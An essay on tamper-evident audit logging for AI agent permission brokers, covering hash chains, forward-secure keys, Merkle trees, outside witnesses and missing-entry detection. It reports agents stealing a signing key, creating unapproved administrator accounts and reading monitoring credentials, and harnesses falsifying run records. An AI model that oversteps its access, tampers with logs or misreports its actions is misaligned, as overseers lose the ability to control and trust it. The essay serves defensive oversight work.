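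Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* considers a computer that keeps a log and that an attacker might take over. If the computer has a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, it can send each entry there immediately, and the attacker can't change the entries already sent. A laboratory's broker nearly always has such a connection. But once attackers control the logging computer, they can make it write whatever they want. Cryptography can't prevent deletion either. That requires a medium nobody can erase, such as a write-once disk. The astronomer Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

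Agents now write much of the code at laboratories, possibly including the broker's, which is a complication Stoll did not face. An agent that can edit the broker could make it skip certain entries without touching the storage. Laboratories should therefore treat permission to change the broker as one of their most sensitive privileges.

Software for running agents rarely has this separation. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness writes a run's record. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software, and the other three keep only a log that the same software writes. Sharif's format at least requires a field naming the writer of any entry that the agent did not write. If the field is missing, a reader should assume the agent wrote the entry.

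### How a hash chain exposes a change

Tamper evidence is meant to reveal whether an intruder who gets into the storage has changed the record. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

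In a hash chain, each hash covers the current entry and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Suppose a trail contains three grants, and an intruder wants to hide which checkpoint Probe-7 read. The intruder changes 40,000 to 10,000 in the second entry. The hashes in the table are made up and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Hash in the original trail | Hash recalculated after the change |
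|---|---|---|
| 1. 13:20, Probe-3, run a large cluster job | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. 14:08, Probe-7, read checkpoint 40,000 | 91ab | 3f68 |
| 3. 15:15, Probe-9, create a storage account | e05d | b2c4 |

A reviewer who recalculates the hashes gets 3f68 for the second entry, but the trail contains 91ab. If the intruder replaces 91ab with 3f68 as well, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because its hash depended on the old value. To hide the change, the intruder has to recalculate every hash to the end of the trail. Anyone who can write to the whole file can do this easily, and the resulting chain is consistent. The reviewer could then detect the change only with a copy of e05d kept somewhere else.

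Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash chain on an artificial log of 10,000 agent actions. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions, and the chain exposed the changes at all but the final entry, which no later hash depends on. The simulated intruder apparently didn't recalculate the later hashes, so the 90% detection rate doesn't apply to one who does.

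### Keys that a later break-in can't use

Schneier and Kelsey found a way to stop an intruder from recalculating entries made before the break-in. They published it again as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The broker and a trusted machine start with a shared secret key, A(0). For each entry, the broker uses the current key to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that nobody can produce without the key. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and destroys the old one. Leaving out some details, the two steps are:

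tag(i) = MAC(A(i), h(i))

A(i+1) = H(A(i))

Anyone with one key can calculate the next key but not the previous one. Suppose agents break into the broker after entry 500. They find the key for entry 501, but they would need A(480) to alter entry 480, and that key no longer exists on the broker. They could delete entries 480 to 500, but they couldn't write convincing replacements. The trusted machine still has A(0), so it can calculate every key and will discover the gap the next time it checks the log.

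*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) gives formal definitions and security proofs for methods of this kind, and applies them to access logs on computers that suffer break-ins. Forward security means that stealing the current key doesn't help anyone forge earlier tags. It doesn't protect entries written after the break-in. Whoever holds A(0) can forge the whole log, so the broker's administrators shouldn't have it.

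The signing key that OpenAI's agents stole in July 2026 signed credentials, so replacing the keys for records would not have stopped its use. Old log entries could have remained trustworthy while the package server kept accepting new tokens forged with the stolen key.

### Proving one entry out of a million

A reviewer has to go through a whole chain to check it. For the broker with 200,000 grants a year, a year's log would be about 100 megabytes at 512 bytes per grant, which a laptop can check in seconds. But logs of every action are much larger, and sometimes an outsider should be able to check one entry without seeing the others. A Merkle tree makes it easier to check both large logs and single entries.

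With four entries, the program hashes each entry, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. It hashes these two combined hashes together to get the root, which depends on every entry. To prove that entry 2 is in the tree, the laboratory supplies the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash for entries 3 and 4. The reviewer hashes entry 2, combines the result with each of these values in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

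*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted the tree for logs that keep growing. Its prototype needed 3 kilobytes to prove that one event was present in a log of 80 million, where a chain might need 800 megabytes. The tree can also prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. An auditor who kept yesterday's root asks the laboratory for a small set of hashes and uses them to calculate both roots. If the laboratory has changed or dropped an old entry, it can't supply hashes that produce both roots.

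Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to keep public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. According to *Right to History* (2026), it now protects billions of certificates.

The main benefit for a laboratory's grants is probably selective disclosure. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a laboratory could show an outside reviewer three grants out of a thousand and prove that those three belong to the trail.

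Encryption also lets the laboratory remove personal data from storage that doesn't allow deletion, by destroying the key. Destroying one event's key isn't enough in this system, because a program can derive it again from the key for the whole batch. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for storage that allows changes, which clears the encrypted contents but keeps the entries themselves, so the chain still verifies.

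### Witnesses outside the laboratory

A laboratory that controls its own log could replace both the entries and the root. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log within the operator's trust domain may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. An intruder who controls the log could also fork it, showing the security team and an auditor different versions that are each internally consistent. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, comparison with roots published elsewhere exposed all ten forks, while neither the chain nor the tree exposed any.

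An outside witness can prevent this by keeping the roots that the laboratory sends at regular intervals. A root reveals almost nothing about the grants, so the witness could be an evaluator such as METR or even a rival company. Sharif's format has an optional field for a timestamp from an independent timestamping service. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that several machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that an intruder who rewrites one log would have to alter the others too. Two laboratories could exchange hashes in the same way.

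Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They estimate that publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They think using a blockchain is justified when organisations in a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. For internal audit, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. That seems right for grant records, since a laboratory and its auditor can choose a witness beforehand.

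The laboratory also needs to send roots often, because entries made since the last root have no outside protection. At one event per second, a batch of 100 fills in less than two minutes. A broker that issues 200,000 grants a year handles about 23 an hour, so the same batch would take more than four hours to fill. On June 26, OpenAI's agents took 22 minutes to get an administrator token and create two accounts. A broker should therefore send a root every few minutes, even if it has issued few grants.

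### Receipts and attestation

According to Zhao, the IETF's AIMS draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident. A separate draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, in a version due to expire in November 2026, describes two ways to give auditors stronger evidence.

The draft uses two protections. The first is a receipt from a transparency log, an append-only log that can't show different histories to different auditors. The receipt is signed proof that the log accepted a particular record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed. The receipts use an IETF architecture called SCITT. The second protection is remote attestation, which uses an architecture called RATS. Attestation provides evidence about the machine that produced a record, including what software it was running. A reviewer could use it to check that the broker was running the approved program rather than a version an agent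 had edited to skip entries.

Neither a transparency log nor attestation ensures that the record is true. A transparency log can issue a receipt for a false statement, and the approved program may contain a mistake. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who leave attestation to future work, add that someone might steal the attestation key.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the services agents use sign receipts for what they observe. If Probe-7 read checkpoint 40,000, the storage service would sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a log that outside witnesses also sign. The owner could then learn about the 140-gigabyte read without relying on Probe-7 or the people operating it. Receipts would help most in linking a grant to its uses, where an agent has a good chance of giving a false picture. But every important service would have to take part, because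 any service that signs no receipts leaves a gap in the record.

### What the protection costs

Protecting the record takes little computing time. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and the record grew from 272 to 512 bytes. The one event in a hundred that closed a batch took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction. Shah and Kathrotia measured medians of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds for different kinds of chained records in their own system, with an average size of 524 bytes.

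At 48 microseconds each, 200,000 grants a year would take less than ten seconds of computing, and ten million tool calls a day would take about eight minutes. Scanning the content of requests takes far longer. Shah and Kathrotia report that the scan in AEGIS, a system that checks tool calls before they run and keeps a signed, chained trail, adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

*NovaFabric* (2026) signs the record of a whole agent session and adds an outside timestamp, using existing methods for protecting software releases. A laboratory wouldn't need to invent any cryptography either. The larger burden is likely to be staff time, since someone has to look after the keys, arrange the witnesses and investigate every mismatch.

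### Finding missing entries

Sequence numbers are the easiest way to detect a missing entry. If the trail goes from 4,712 to 4,714, entry 4,713 is missing. This doesn't work if the broker never numbered the event, or if an intruder deletes everything after 4,712.

A regular signal helps with the second problem. The example broker receives a grant request about every two and a half minutes on average, so ten quiet minutes would attract no attention. If the broker also writes an empty entry every minute and another machine checks for it, the laboratory can quickly detect a deletion or outage. An intruder who controls the broker could keep writing these entries while omitting selected grants, so the laboratory also needs records from another source.

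Zhao proves that signatures and chains on an organisation's own entries cannot establish that every action followed the policy if the organisation could have left out a violation. Leaving one out doesn't affect the signatures on the remaining entries.

Dai and colleagues tested this on coding agents. They gave one harness a hash chain over its own records, then made it falsify those records in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 records passed the chain's verification because the harness computed the hashes after making the changes. A ledger kept outside the harness exposed every falsification. It covered traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed.

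Entries can also be missing for innocent reasons. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs that Dai and colleagues had not tampered with. It accepts only one call at a time, and when the model sent several, it rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Reading the records carefully was a poor substitute for checking them against the ledger. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked models and people to identify the altered records. The last row of the table comes from separate runs, for which they fixed the rules for comparing the two records in advance.

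| How the check worked | Altered records detected | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 read the record | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro read the record | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro read the record | 85% | 42% |
| Three people read it and voted | 37% | 10% |
| A program compared it with the ledger | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

When asked which of their cited passages rested on more than the agent's own words, the models also overstated the share by 18 to 55 percentage points.

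The comparison program had weaknesses too. It wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records in an earlier set until Dai and colleagues extended its list of exceptions. When they gave a model the rules and asked it to add false passages that the program would miss, all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence succeeded. After a one-line repair, the program caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

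In their hardest test, which resembles the falsified tool calls in METR's transcripts, Dai and colleagues changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The ledger's copy of the model's traffic contained the same false result, so comparing it with the record would not have revealed the change. But the ledger also recorded separately whether each program had failed, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. A laboratory that suspects a false tool output therefore needs a record of what the machine did, made by something the agent can't control.

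For grants, the best second records come from storage, networks and cloud accounts. The storage log can reveal a checkpoint read with no matching grant, and network equipment can show 140 gigabytes leaving the laboratory. If the laboratory rents its computers, the cloud company may keep its own record of new accounts. Amazon's CloudTrail is one such log, with files protected by chained hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that its users have to trust Amazon, but this is less of a problem when the suspect is the laboratory's own agent.

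The second record is useful only if the agent can't tamper with both. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool. If one administrator account can delete both the broker's trail and the storage log, an agent that gains access to that account can delete them too, leaving no records to compare.

### Does cryptography protect the weakest part?

A hash chain preserves a statement whether or not it is true. If Probe-7 gives a false reason at 14:02, the chain proves only that the broker recorded that reason and that nobody has changed it since. It would be a serious mistake for a reviewer to treat a valid chain as a sign of honesty.

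The chain also does not record actions that bypass the broker, such as the creation of unapproved administrator accounts at OpenAI. Shah and Kathrotia also leave unlogged routes as an open problem in their design, along with agents that flood the harness with events.

Elaborate cryptography arguably protects the wrong part of the system. In the OpenAI incident, agents shared one credential, the company had no list of approved privileges, and responders let a run continue after discovering unauthorised activity. A Merkle tree would not have fixed any of these problems. Crosby and Wallach similarly point out that, even in their own design, tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. A laboratory with only enough staff for one improvement should match its administrator accounts against approved requests rather than set up a blockchain.

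I think this is a good argument about priorities, but it doesn't justify going without a chain. If future agents reach the log storage, which OpenAI's agents did not, a chain with recent roots stored outside the laboratory could be the only way to find out what they changed. A chain requires very few resources, but the laboratory has to set it up before the break-in.

The laboratory can also test whether anyone is checking the record. Once a month, someone outside the security team could create a harmless administrator account without a request and withhold one of the roots regularly sent to the witness. If nobody has asked about either by the end of the week, the problem is a lack of checking, which better cryptography won't fix.
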